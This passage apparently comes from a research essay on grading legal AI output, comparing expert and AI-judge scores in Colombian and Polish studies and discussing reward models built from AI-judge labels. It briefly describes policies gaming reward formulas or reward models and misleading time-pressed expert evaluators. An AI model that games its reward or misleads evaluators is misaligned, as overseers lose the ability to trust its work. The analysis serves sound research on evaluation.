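The Colombian study gives the clearest comparison between experts and an AI grader. A legal expert, helped by the two students, scored answers behind 323 of the AI judge's decisions. They saw the same text as the judge, but not its verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer. The team's average score was 2.85 out of 5, and the AI judge's was 2.32. The team rated 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge rated 8.8% useful. Because the share rated useful differed far more than the average scores, a reward of 1 for useful answers and 0 for the rest would depend heavily on who graded them.

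In Poland, by contrast, the AI grader was too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared an official examining committee's marks for AI-written exam work with those of GPT-4o, which had the same criteria and the correct analysis. GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and logical flow, and largely overlooked the weaknesses that the committee found. Since one AI grader was too strict and another too generous, a trainer can't apply a standard correction. To measure the difference, people and the grader both need to mark some of the same answers. These studies all concern legal writing, and none has experts grade an AI's negotiating.

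Training tends to use experts indirectly. For LexReward, legal experts helped Cai and colleagues decide what a good answer contains, but formulas and an AI judge gave the scores. The formula for style rewards an answer for resembling Chinese court documents in features such as sentence length, legal vocabulary and conjunction frequency. A policy could improve on all of these without making a better argument.

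In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues had four language models answer 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The models worked from sets of legal passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. An AI judge labelled the answers, and a fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 preferences for training reward models. For example, when the passages were insufficient, the rule preferred an answer that noted the gap. When the researchers rebuilt the preferences from other AI judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same direction and only 1.2% reversed. The AI judges agreed strongly, but the Polish result shows that an AI judge can still miss what lawyers would notice.

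Having experts rate every attempt would take too long to be practical. The AI buyer trained on Amazon products took part in about 31,000 negotiations. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and a panel of three would need three times that. A trainer would have to collect ratings for a small sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. The policy would then learn to score well on the reward model, even where its predictions differ from what the experts would say. Having experts rate every attempt would remove the reward model's errors but not the experts' own. Lawyers short of time might be as easy to mislead as the evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

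None of these studies compares training on blind expert ratings with training on wins and losses. The experiment proposed at the end of the last section could include this comparison by adding a group of models trained with a reward model fitted to such ratings. The experts would need to keep rating new briefs during training, because ratings of early briefs are a poor guide to the quality of the unusual briefs that a heavily trained policy writes.
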